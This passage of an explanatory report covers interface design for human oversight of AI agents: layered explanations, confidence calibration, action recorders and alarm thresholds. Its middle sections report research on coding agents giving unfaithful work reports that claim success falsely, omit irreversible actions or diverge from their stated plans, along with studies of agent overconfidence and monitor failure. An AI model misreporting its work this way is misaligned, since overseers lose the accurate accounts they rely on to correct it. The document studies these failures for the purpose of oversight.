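| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | under 5 seconds |
| 2 | An aircraft's place in the order and the main reason for a change | under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data behind the change | under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for review after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

A controller gets the second level by pointing at an aircraft and the third by clicking on it. For the second level, the designers tried several explanations and chose the simplest, which gives the time the aircraft should use the runway. Controllers said this would be enough at busy times and that they would look at the data when traffic was light. The time limits are design targets. Venditti and colleagues had tried only early prototypes with controllers and had not yet measured whether the layers led to better decisions.

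Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, designed a similar display for fighter pilots who supervise several drones. It always shows three levels: the plan's expected success rate, its overall risk and compliance with the objectives, and a row of icons for matters such as timing and danger to each group of aircraft. An icon is grey if all is well and turns yellow or red if not. In their example, a new missile site cuts the expected success rate to 40%, and a red icon shows that the pilot's own drones are in danger. The pilot can click on an icon for details or compare two alternative plans side by side.

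In earlier studies by the same group, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal states with such icons, but fighter pilots had not yet evaluated this interface. The icons reflect only the planner's data, so if a missile site is missing from that data, they all stay grey and the pilot has no reason to click.

Layers therefore help only if operators open the right one at the right time. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments on the vehicle-selection task. Participants did some missions with less detail, some with more, and some where they could choose. The extra detail appeared immediately and didn't clutter the screen, yet the 73 people in the first experiment chose it on only 39% of missions, and the 88 people in the second chose it on 43%. In the second experiment, 24% of participants never opened it.

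People were no more accurate when they could choose the level of detail than when it was fixed. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 0.91 with a choice, 0.92 with full detail and 0.88 with less detail, and the correct rejection rate didn't differ reliably. People also rated their workload higher when they had a choice. Full detail didn't reliably improve sensitivity in that experiment, so people had little to gain by choosing it.

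People chose more detail for missions that looked difficult. They rated the missions where they opened it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, and the others 3.9. They didn't choose it reliably more often when the screen marked a mission as high-risk (40% against 37%). People are therefore least likely to open the details of a plan that looks easy but contains a serious mistake. For the monthly letter, "Nine of the notes contain names" should appear on the first layer, and only the supporting evidence should need a click.

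### Who writes the summary

Agents usually write their own summaries. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Their published rates imply that about one in five of the claims they could check was false or unsupported.

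The study also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the old version. A reviewer who followed a link to the evidence would have found real tests and a real health check. The link helps only if the reviewer also checks that the evidence is about the right version in the right place. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so subtler ones may be more common than it suggests.

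Correcting these errors took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6), not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

Summaries also mislead by omission. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the final report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Their method overstated the omissions because it matched each claim to at most one action, so "updated five files" counted as one. Summaries are also supposed to leave things out, but it is more worrying that the reports covered no larger a share of the work in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent. The overall figure also doesn't show whether reports mentioned the actions that mattered most, such as the 1,148 commands in the logs that matched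 a pattern for irreversible commands.

Language models also overstate findings when they summarise other people's work. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested ten models on research papers. Summaries by six of them were significantly more likely than the original texts to contain generalised conclusions. On a coastguard screen, the same error would turn "had enough fuel on three test flights" into "has enough fuel". The rate of overgeneralisation varied a great deal between models, and Claude models did best. The rate was 76% lower when the researchers set temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to 0 instead of 0.7. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the study is better evidence that designers should measure the problem than of its current size.

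The alternative is an independent recorder, a program that logs the agent's actions and their effects without relying on the agent's description of them. Hossain and colleagues built one for their interface. In a separate test on 120 situations where the next action would break the user's restriction, it raised an alert in 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" in six. It also raised five false alerts in 120 harmless situations. Each check took about 24 milliseconds, so it would hardly reduce the time the operator has.

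A recorder can report only what it captures, and when the researchers removed part of the record, detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. The recorder needs to capture effects as well as commands. In the pizza task, a log of "add to cart" commands could have repeated the agent's mistake, while a record of the cart's contents would have shown two items.

Participants in the approval study saw only correct statements, so the results don't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent. An interface could reasonably take the action, objects and effects from the recorder and show the agent's explanation separately, labelled as the agent's.

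### Whether stated reasons match the work

A recorder can log what an agent does but not why. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research that found a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. In their own data, only 11.5% of sessions contained any of the agent's reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, so the text was probably already a summary.

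An agent's stated plans are easier to check than its reasons. In 535 sessions, agents stated their plans both as a task list and in prose, and the two overlapped by only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task lists mostly came early and followed the user's request, while the prose came later and described the next few steps in detail. An operator could therefore approve the task list without necessarily approving the steps described in the prose.

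The further the work departed from the plan, the more the final report resembled the plan rather than the work, although reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. An operator who reads only the report could therefore miss the largest departures from the plan. The comparison was coarse because it sorted everything into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. It also left out sessions in which the agent never stated a plan.

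Designers can test some reasons by changing the facts. If the planning software gives wind as its reason for choosing the surface vehicle, they can run the same case without the wind. If the recommendation stays the same, wind alone didn't determine the choice. An officer with 25 seconds can't do this, so the designer has to run the test on a batch of cases beforehand and remove any type of reason that often fails it.

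### Checking summaries against the record

The methods that Yang and colleagues and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used can be adapted into a routine check for a control room:

1. Pick summaries at random from those that operators actually saw. Take a second sample from cases in which the agent changed its plan, and report it separately.
2. Use the record as it stood when the agent or program wrote the summary. A later repair doesn't make an earlier claim true.
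3. Split each summary into claims that can be right or wrong.
4. Find the evidence for each claim, and check that it concerns the same object, version and conditions. Mark the claim as supported, unfaithful or impossible to determine.
5. Go through the log in the other direction. List every action that sent, deleted, spent or published something, and see whether the summary mentions it.
6. Have a second person check the verdicts, and settle disagreements by going back to the record.
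7. Report the share of summaries with at least one unfaithful claim, the share of important actions left out, and the share of claims that nobody could determine.

If 30 summaries contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about one in ten.

The fourth step takes the most time, and a language model can do part of it. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a checker that goes through a report claim by claim, looking for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60% and 79%. The instructions made a large difference, although the people who designed the checker also judged which claims were unfaithful.

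Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got worse results from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared its verdicts with a human reader's on 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the reader rejected, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A station that uses a model for this work should have people recheck some of the claims it accepts as well as those it flags, because any errors it misses will be among the accepted claims.

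## Showing how uncertain the plan is

A summary can match the record exactly and still leave out how likely the plan is to work, so interfaces often add a sign of uncertainty, such as a percentage, a range or a faded icon. An officer with 25 seconds for the whole decision can spend perhaps two or three seconds on that sign, and "60%" beside a search plan could mean several things.

### Three kinds of doubt

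Doubt about the inputs means that the facts the software started from may be wrong, for example because the last wind reading is six hours old. The spread of outcomes is the range of results that are possible even when those facts are right. For example, the aerial vehicle may return with anything from 12% to 28% of its fuel. The chance of a wrong recommendation is the probability that the other vehicle would have been the better choice.

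These can vary independently. If 12% of the fuel is enough to land safely, the wide range gives the officer no reason to reject the plan. If the two vehicles score almost the same, the chance that the software picked the worse one may be close to half, but picking the worse one then makes little difference. They also call for different responses. An old wind reading is a reason to phone the lighthouse, a wide range is a reason to look at the worst outcome in it, and a high chance of error is a reason to check the whole plan more closely.

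Tatasciore and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty about conditions from confidence in the advice. An operator who learns that fog may slow a vehicle still has to work out how closely to check the advice. A statement of confidence in the advice lets the operator decide this faster, but it doesn't show where the advice might be wrong.

As with the overlooked headwind, none of these figures can reflect a fact that the planner has missed.

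### Checking whether the percentages are right

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. If a planner is calibrated, nine in ten of the plans it marks "90%" turn out to be right. To check this, an assessor groups past recommendations by stated confidence and counts. Suppose the coastguard station has 200 recommendations on file and has since established which were right:

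| Stated confidence | Plans | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 2 points |
| 75% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 15 points |

Researchers usually condense such a table into the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of plans in each group:

- Calibration error = sum over groups of (plans in group ÷ all plans) × |share right − average stated confidence|

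Here it is 0.07, or 7 percentage points. This single figure doesn't show that the planner is overconfident mainly about its doubtful plans, where the officer relies on the label most. The bottom row is also the least certain. With 40 plans, the true share of correct plans could be from about 31% to 60%, so the station needs more cases before it changes the label.

A planner's percentages can be well calibrated without being useful. If 75% of all plans are right and the planner marks every one "75%", its calibration is perfect, but the officer learns nothing about the particular plan on the screen. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well the percentages separate right plans from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right plan has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every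 right plan has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one. The planner in the table scores about 0.72.

### Confidence labels in the vehicle study

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues tested a simple indicator on the vehicle-selection task. For 67 of the 131 students, the Recommender's advice came with the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and training explained that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were perfectly calibrated, as the counts for every 100 missions show:

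| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 |

The labels brought no overall benefit. Students who saw them had a hit rate of 0.89 and a correct rejection rate of 0.72, compared with 0.88 and 0.73 for students who didn't. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without. Decision times, workload, trust and usability ratings didn't differ reliably either.

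The students did pay attention to the labels, however, because they behaved differently from one mission to the next:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

High confidence made students accept more plans, both good and bad, with no reliable change in their ability to tell the two apart. The figures for bad plans under high confidence are rough because each student saw only five such plans with each display.

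Tatasciore and colleagues expected a low-confidence label to prompt people to check the bar graphs showing the Recommender's calculation, so that the fuller display would help most on those missions. They found no sign of this. Students spent longer on low-confidence missions but judged them no better.

### What the labels could have achieved

Arithmetic on the same 100 missions shows how much the results depend on what people do with a label. The table's figure of 83% for unaided judgement is an assumption, in line with the students' practice runs.

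| Policy | Right out of 50, highly confident | Right out of 50, somewhat confident | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Accept high, reject low | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Judge everything unaided | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |
| Accept high, judge low unaided | 45 | 41.5 | 86.5 |
| What the students did | 44 | 41 | 85 |

Rejecting every plan with the low label is the worst policy. It gets ten fewer missions right than accepting everything, because advice marked 60% is still right more often than wrong. The best policy in the table uses the label to decide which plans to check carefully. It beats the students by only one or two missions in a hundred, but it takes less time. Unaided decisions took about 14 seconds in practice. If accepting a plan without checking takes three seconds, this policy needs about 14 minutes for 100 missions. The students with labels averaged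 11 seconds a mission, or 18 minutes per 100.

No policy could have gained much more in accuracy. In the signal-detection model, an operator with a d′ of 1.95 gets about 87 of 100 missions right with the best single cut-off, and about 88 with the best cut-off for each label. A calibrated label with an AUROC of 0.70, which is what these counts give, adds little for someone who already evaluates the plans well, and its main use is to show where to spend time.

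The calculation assumes several things that a real control room may not have:

- The labels are calibrated, and the operator believes them.
- Low-confidence plans are no harder for people than the others. This held in the experiment because the researchers assigned labels at random among the right plans and among the wrong ones. In practice, a case that confuses the software may well confuse the officer too. Judging those plans unaided still beats accepting them as long as the officer gets more than 60% right.
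- The operator has the time and information to judge a plan without the software's help.
- Both kinds of mistake cost the same. Accepting every high-confidence plan lets all five bad ones through. In total, the policy accepts eight or nine bad plans, while the students accepted seven. If accepting a bad plan is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the students' own way of deciding comes out slightly ahead.

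### Pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice

An older experiment had a better result. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a decision aid for ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

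Tatasciore and colleagues report that many of these pilots said they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low. This meant rejecting the low-confidence advice that was correct, but the habit mostly served them well because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice. The same habit on the vehicle task would have produced the 65 in the table.

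A "low" label therefore leaves out what the operator most needs to know: whether the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong. The wide gap between 89% and 25% may also explain why confidence information helped the pilots but not the students, whose labels were closer together, at 90% and 60%. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest another reason. Their students had nothing else to do, whereas graded alarms have helped people who were busy with a second task. If so, an operator with very little time to check a plan would depend more on the label, and its calibration would matter more.

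### Words, numbers and pictures

The same doubt can appear on the coastguard screen in several formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Words | "Somewhat confident" |
| Percentage | "60% sure" |
| Frequency | "Right in 6 of 10 similar cases" |
| Range | "Fuel on return: 12% to 28% on 9 flights in 10" |
| Dot display | 20 dots along a fuel scale, each an equally likely result, with one below 12% |
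| Set of possible answers | "Northern route or coastal route; the other six ruled out" |

The first three mostly suit the chance of a wrong recommendation, while ranges and dots suit the spread of outcomes. A range needs its "9 in 10" because the officer can't otherwise tell whether 10% is unusual or impossible. Conformal prediction can produce sets that contain the right answer in a fixed share of cases. For a choice between two vehicles, a set holds either one vehicle or both, so it works like a two-level label. A set is more useful when the software can rule out six of eight routes.

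*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a review for the US Army, covers research on several of these formats. People given numerical probabilities decided no better than people given words such as "likely", and sometimes worse. One reason is that people misread probabilities near the ends of the scale. A change from 50% to 55% moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.22:1, while a change from 95% to 99% moves them from 19:1 to 99:1. An officer may see almost no difference between 95% and 99%, though plans with a 95% chance of success fail five times as often.

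Two officers may interpret a verbal label such as "somewhat confident" differently. The vehicle study avoided this by teaching the students what each label meant. A frequency such as "6 of 10" shows the meaning on the screen but takes a second or so longer to read.

Showing uncertainty visually worked well in several of the experiments that Cha and colleagues describe. In one by Finger and Bisantz, people judged whether an icon stood for a hostile object (a skull and crossbones) or a friendly one (a dove). The display blurred the icon in proportion to the uncertainty. People who saw only the blurred icons did better than people who also saw a probability. In an air-defence prototype by Riveiro and colleagues, red circles marked uncertainty about an aircraft's position, and the thickness of a yellow line marked uncertainty about sensor values. Users who saw these marks needed significantly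 fewer attempts to reach a final identification than users who didn't.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite less encouraging experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people judged whether an image held more blue or more orange dots. An aid showed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage, and none of these formats helped people use its advice better. This may conflict less with the icon experiments than it seems to, because all of Bartlett and McCarley's formats were numbers that people had to interpret, while a blurred icon needs no arithmetic.

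Showing uncertainty can also change how confident people feel without changing how well they decide. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned shifts from a forecast felt less confident in their decisions when the display included the forecast's uncertainty. Earlier studies of prediction intervals, which are ranges like the one for fuel, had found the reverse. Adding the forecast's past performance didn't restore confidence. But confidence was not significantly related to how well people did the task, so the drop isn't evidence that their schedules got worse.

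Few of these comparisons involved a strict time limit. The vehicle study allowed 25 seconds and expressed uncertainty in words. The second IMPACT experiment gave people two minutes for each plan and had its best results with a display that marked uncertain items and explained why in text beside them. Cha and colleagues caution that signs of uncertainty may not help much under severe time pressure. None of these experiments compared frequencies, dots and sets under a half-minute limit, so a station that wants to use them would have to run that comparison itself.

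In the IMPACT work, marking an outcome as uncertain was useful even without a number, especially when the display could give the cause. Cha and colleagues give the example of a road near the east gate whose condition is unknown. An operator who knows this can act on it, for example by asking someone at the gate, but has no specific way to act on "72%".

### How well language models know when they are wrong

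Planning software that compares two vehicles can calculate its confidence from a record of past missions. The simplest method for an agent built on a language model is to prompt the model for a confidence estimate, but that estimate may be only weakly related to the agent's past performance.

Some models are reasonably well calibrated on single questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found calibration errors of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, which were right about 76% of the time. The worst model it lists, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an error of 0.34 and was right 55% of the time. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

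How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to find evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100%. Those 123 answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. At that confidence, about two should have been wrong, but 21 were. If nearly every answer is labelled "98%", the label can't help an operator choose which ones to check. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings were spread more widely over the scale.

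*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) found a much larger gap on research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, since it would tend to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its ranking was still somewhat informative, because more often than not it gave higher chances to the problems it went on to solve than to those it didn't.

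Studies of agents that work through long tasks are closer to the operator's situation. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | AUROC |
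|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Newer models have replaced these three, and with 100 tasks the AUROC figures are uncertain by about 0.12 either way. All three figures are still below 0.70, the AUROC of the labels in the vehicle study, and even those labels brought no overall benefit.

In all three models, estimates made before the work, from the task description and existing code, separated successes from failures slightly but not significantly better than estimates made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the solution failed.

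The reviewing agents did better when told to look for faults. In one task, an agent doing the ordinary review gave a one-line addition an 85% chance of working. An agent told to look for faults gave it 25%, having correctly noticed that a later part of the program would drop the new information. Across all tasks, this instruction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but roughly doubled the cost.

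For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the fault-finding review lowered estimates by the same amount for good and bad work. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit the record reduced the calibration error to 0.01. A station could do the same with its own log, so that a stated 73% appears on screen as 35%. Rescaling corrects the percentages but leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help the officer pick out the bad plans.

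### Doubt about the request

A low confidence percentage from an agent may also mean that the instruction was unclear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had agents report two figures at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how much the request left unspecified. If the second figure reached a threshold, the agent had to ask the user for clarification. On household and shopping tasks where half the requests lacked a detail, such as which object to move, agents using this method were better at judging when to ask.

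Averaged over five models and all the tests, agents completed slightly fewer tasks when they reported both figures (27.0%) than when they reported a single confidence (28.6%), apparently because they spent part of their reasoning on the extra question. Separating the figures could still save an operator time. The officer can answer "Which station should get the letter?" in a few seconds, but after reading "55% sure" might check all 12 steps for a mistake that isn't there.

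### How readers take hedged wording

Language models can also express doubt in a sentence. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI partner had placed items correctly. They rated the AI's apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100 when its wording was generic and at 58.5 when it hedged. Hedged wording was one of the two conditions with the best decisions, but it was also among those that felt least smooth. People with the generic wording accepted nearly everything and found the exchange the most fluent. A designer who chose between the two by user satisfaction would therefore pick the generic wording, despite its worse decisions.

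Where an interface marks uncertainty also affects how people use the AI's answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words or parts of words, on the relations between items in an answer, and on the whole answer. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more without helping them find errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, and they reported relying more on the AI. People may have assumed that the marks already covered everything that needed checking. If software highlights two doubtful figures in a plan, operators could likewise miss a serious mistake in a third.

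*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their decisions moves towards the level the AI displays, so an overconfident agent may make officers overconfident too. People aren't well calibrated to begin with. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people classify vessels on a simulated surveillance screen without any AI, then answer true-or-false questions about the situation. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points.

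### How uncertainty builds up over a long plan

An agent can be rightly confident in each step of a plan that is likely to fail, because the risks add up, as they did in the 12-step plan. With 20 independent steps at 99% each, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Small errors in the estimated success rate for each step add up too. If the true rate is 98%, the whole plan succeeds 67% of the time, and at 95%, only 36%. An officer who sees "99%" beside each of 20 steps is unlikely to work this out in half a minute.

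Multiplying the steps' success rates to get the plan's assumes that the steps fail independently, which is rarely true of real plans. Suppose all 20 steps of a plan use the same map, and all of them fail when it is wrong, which happens in one run out of 100. If nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole plan. If instead each step still succeeds 99% of the time but no two ever fail in the same run, the plan succeeds only 80% of the time. When each step succeeds 95% of the time, the plan's success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, so even perfectly calibrated step figures don't determine how likely the plan is to work.

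*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and tests four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were indeed linked. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

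Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence usually fell as the work went on. Estimates dropped in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. But confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a falling percentage gives an operator little reason to step in, at least with these models.

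A combined confidence score can look more informative than it is. In Matsnev's tests on simulated household tasks, a score built by multiplying step confidences predicted failure very well, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1. But replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using 1 divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Long runs had usually gone wrong, and the score mostly reflected the number of steps. An assessor should always compare a confidence display with a simple step count, which is easy to show.

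Training can improve an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating the chance that the whole task would succeed, instead of the chance that its next step was right. On recordings from three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A predictor that used only step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three environments. In live runs, the trained agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its estimates could help a designer decide which tasks to give the agent, but they help an officer much less in judging the attempt on the screen.

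The office agent's record on whole tasks, such as "Officers had to correct 6 of the last 20 monthly letters", is more dependable than its own estimate. The record covers errors at every step and any links between them. It is still rough, since 6 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%, and it leaves out any mistakes the officers didn't notice.

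## Signalling risk

A useful definition of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity and whether anyone could reverse it. A monthly letter that needs correcting three times in ten may worry the duty officer less than a search plan that fails once in fifty, because the officer can send a corrected letter but can't bring back a vehicle that has come down in the sea.

### What a single score hides

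The simplest risk display multiplies probability by severity and turns the result into a score or a colour. Suppose the coastguard station rates severity from 1 to 100, and the screen shows amber for any score between 1 and 5:

| Possible harm | Probability | Severity | Can anyone reverse it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files a report under the wrong date | 40% | 5 | Yes, in a minute | 2 |
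| Aerial vehicle turns back before it has covered the area | 10% | 20 | Partly, with a second flight | 2 |
| Agent sends a missing person's medical notes to another organisation | 2% | 100 | No | 2 |

The officer sees three identical amber marks but needs to respond to each differently. The agent can file the report, and someone can correct the date later. The flight needs a wind check, and the officer should open the message before it goes out. The score leaves out reversibility, and the officer can't tell from it whether the risk is a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. The warning "2% chance that this message contains medical notes. Nobody can recall it." gives the missing facts and takes about three seconds to read.

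### When to interrupt the operator

Even three seconds is too long to spend on every action, so the software needs a rule for when to warn. Let p be the probability of harm. If the software warns, the warning is wasted only when nothing is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If the software stays silent, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when:

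- p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For example, a headwind may force the aerial vehicle to turn back. A false alarm delays the launch by two minutes while the officer phones the lighthouse. A missed warning loses 38 minutes of search time. The threshold for warning is 2 ÷ (2 + 38), or 5%. At a 10% chance of a headwind, warning loses an average of 1.8 minutes and staying silent loses 3.8. At 3%, warning loses 1.9 minutes and staying silent loses 1.1, so the software should stay silent.

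If the wind would instead bring the vehicle down, and replacing it would take 398 minutes away from the search, the threshold drops to 0.5%. Irreversible harm therefore justifies a warning at a much lower probability.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. It also counts each alarm separately, although a false alarm may make the officer slower to respond to later alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reports that designers in almost all safety-related workplaces set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false.

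### Why most warnings are false

When harmful actions are rare, even a good monitor gives mostly false warnings. Suppose one agent action in 200 is harmful. A monitor catches 89% of those, like the recorder that Hossain and colleagues built, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 20,000 actions:

| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (19,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 89 | 995 |
| No warning | 11 | 18,905 |

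Only 89 of the 1,084 warnings are true, or about 8%.

Hossain and colleagues reported that 95.5% of alerts in their test were right. The recorder wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless cases, close to the 5% assumed here. The main difference from the example here is that half of their test cases were violations. Anyone assessing a monitor should therefore check how common violations were in the test before relying on such a figure. The 4% comes from only 120 cases, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 9%. At 2%, about 18% of the warnings in the example would be true, and at 9%, about 5% would be. For half of the warnings to be true, the monitor could flag at most 0.45% of harmless actions.

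Under the threshold rule, a warning that is right 8% of the time is still worth giving if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If each check takes 30 seconds, the officer spends nine hours on the 1,084 warnings, compared with 167 hours to review all 20,000 actions. But this saving depends on the officer still checking a warning properly after eleven false ones in a row.

### What repeated false alarms do to response

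Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), a study of intensive care nursing, defines alarm fatigue as slower and less frequent responses to alarms from medical devices. It reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 99% of intensive care alarms were false or clinically insignificant. That range includes correct readings that needed no treatment, so the share of false alarms is lower.

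In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. At the two busier ones, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. About 340,000 of the alarms were technical, meaning the monitor couldn't read the patient's vital signs, for example because a sensor had come loose.

Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. When there were 48 more alarms an hour, staff took about ten seconds longer to confirm the less severe alarms, but less than half a second longer to confirm the most severe ones. Staff therefore seem to keep responding quickly to the worst alarms at the expense of the others. However, less severe alarms fall silent by themselves if the patient's readings return to normal, which probably explains part of the delay.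 Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were true.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students check containers in a simulated chemical plant while also doing arithmetic for chemical orders. When an alarm flagged a container, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, with no information besides the alarm. The penalty for repairing a good container was the same as for ignoring a bad one.

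One group had an alarm with only two states, on and off. It flagged 68 of 100 containers, and 43% of those alarms were correct. The researchers told participants this figure after a practice session. Participants then responded to only 38 of the 68 alarms, an example of the cry-wolf effect.

The participants had some reason to ignore alarms. Responding to all 68 would have meant about 39 unnecessary repairs, while ignoring them all would have left about 29 bad containers. Their mix of the two produced about 35 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an officer who receives warnings that are right 8% of the time has even more reason to ignore them. But if the officer checked only 56% of the monitor's warnings, the share that these students answered, about 50 of the 100 harmful actions would be stopped instead of 89.

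More false alarms don't always lead to fewer responses, though. In a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds in both the more reliable and the less reliable condition. The paper cites earlier simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. A station therefore can't predict its officers' responses from the false-alarm rate alone.

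### Graded alarms

A graded alarm also shows how likely it is to be right. Wiczorek and colleagues gave two other groups alarm systems that flagged the same number of containers but divided the alerts into levels. The three-stage system (counting "all clear" as a stage) had 16 red alarms that were right 88% of the time and 52 yellow warnings that were right 29% of the time. The four-stage system split the 52 warnings into 18 amber ones that were right half the time and 34 yellow ones that were right 18% of the time.

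Participants had only the alarm to go on, so the share of alerts they answered at each level gives rough counts of their mistakes:

| | Two-state | Three-stage | Four-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts answered, out of 68 | 38 | 28 | 29 |
| Unnecessary repairs | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Flagged bad containers left unrepaired | 13 | 12 | 9 |

Both graded systems cut unnecessary repairs, but the differences in missed containers were not statistically significant. With the four-stage system, people answered all the red alarms, most of the amber ones and only one of the 34 yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that people may have treated yellow as green, in which case a two-state alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well.

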